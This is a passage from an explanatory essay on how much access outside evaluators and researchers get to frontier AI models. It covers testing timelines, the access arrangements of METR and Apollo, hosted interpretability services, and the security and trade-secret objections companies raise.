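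Government institutes can more easily publish bad news because they don't need company funding. But they still rely on companies to provide the models, often before release and at short notice. Charnock and colleagues report that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. Testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A longer period has a drawback, because the company may still be changing the model and could release something different from what the testers saw.

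Private evaluators work under agreements that outsiders can't always inspect. *Model access for third-parties* prompted an argument about this, in which one participant asked whether METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, could complain publicly if a company refused it access. Someone who develops METR's methods replied that it would depend on the agreement, that METR normally describes its access in its report on a model, and that METR has editorial control. This person admitted that the reply was partly a guess.

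Others in the discussion saw good reasons for discretion. If an evaluator's special access were public, hackers might try to steal its passwords, and other organisations would press the company for the same access. Critics answered that a company can easily ignore such requests, and that evaluators shouldn't make excuses on the companies' behalf. The critics have the better case. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had, and a model that passed a week of black-box questions has passed a much weaker test than one whose activations the auditors could examine.

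Details of outside evaluators' access sometimes become public. METR has said that OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards. According to a comment in the same discussion, Apollo did not have a version of Claude Fable without the safeguards that restrict help with AI research. In another case, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That assurance is useful, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

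Hosted services give researchers the most independence. Through NDIF in the United States and a European counterpart, eDIF, researchers can examine a model's activations and publish whatever they find without asking the model's developer. These services offer only open-weight models, so they help researchers who lack hardware but not those who want to study Claude's internals.

Any scheme that selects researchers will miss some good ones. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that choosing people by priority areas of expertise may overlook unforeseen contributions. For example, the logit lens came from a pseudonymous blogger, who would have had difficulty applying to a scheme that required an institution and a research plan.

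### Why companies refuse, and the replies

Security is the companies' most serious reason for restricting access. Someone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards and misuse it, and weights can't be recalled once they leak. More limited access is also risky, because an evaluator who tests a company's filters learns how to get past them, and that knowledge would help an attacker who stole it.

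Even numbers that look harmless can reveal trade secrets about a model's design. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that outsiders can work out some of a model's internal dimensions from its next-token probabilities alone. Activations and gradients reveal more. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

Giving outside researchers access also takes staff time. Someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and watch for misuse, often in the weeks before a release, when the people who know the model best are busiest.

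The usual reply to the security objection is that outsiders can send experiments to the company's own servers or work on its premises, so the weights never leave. Charnock and colleagues add precautions that other industries use with auditors, such as temporary accounts, records of everything a visitor does, and access only to what the task requires. Non-disclosure agreements can address some of the remaining risk, though they somewhat limit what researchers can publish.

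These replies are convincing about access for a few trusted evaluators, but less so about access for hundreds of academics. Techniques exist that would let strangers run experiments without seeing sensitive information, but Charnock and colleagues say they still need to become more efficient and less cumbersome. One of them, the secure enclave (a sealed computing environment), requires all the parties to be online at the same time.

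RUSI, a British defence think tank, has set up a group of experts from AI companies, evaluators and the security field to work on such problems. The resulting paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (RUSI, 2026), covers evaluation companies and independent researchers, but not government regulators or open models.

Charnock and colleagues think the benefits of deeper access may outweigh the drawbacks, partly because companies often arrange outside assessments that no law requires. This is weak support, because a company that volunteers for a week of black-box testing may have concluded that this much scrutiny helps its reputation and that more would not. Some resistance to deeper access also looks like ordinary lobbying. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source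 code, but Casper and colleagues note that Google offered no evidence for this.

A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* is more hopeful, arguing that companies' own security needs, rather than goodwill, could make outside access easier. The commenter expects that as models become more valuable, companies will worry more about spies and careless staff. They will want internal systems that let employees fine-tune a model or examine its activations without being able to steal it. Once a company has built such a system, opening it to a smaller number of outsiders would add little cost or risk.

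Even then, a company would have more reason to give access to some outsiders than others. An evaluator's report can reassure customers and governments before a release, and the European code calls for companies to give evaluators appropriate access. A university group studying how Claude stores facts can't offer that benefit, and the code's provisions on evaluation were not written for such groups.
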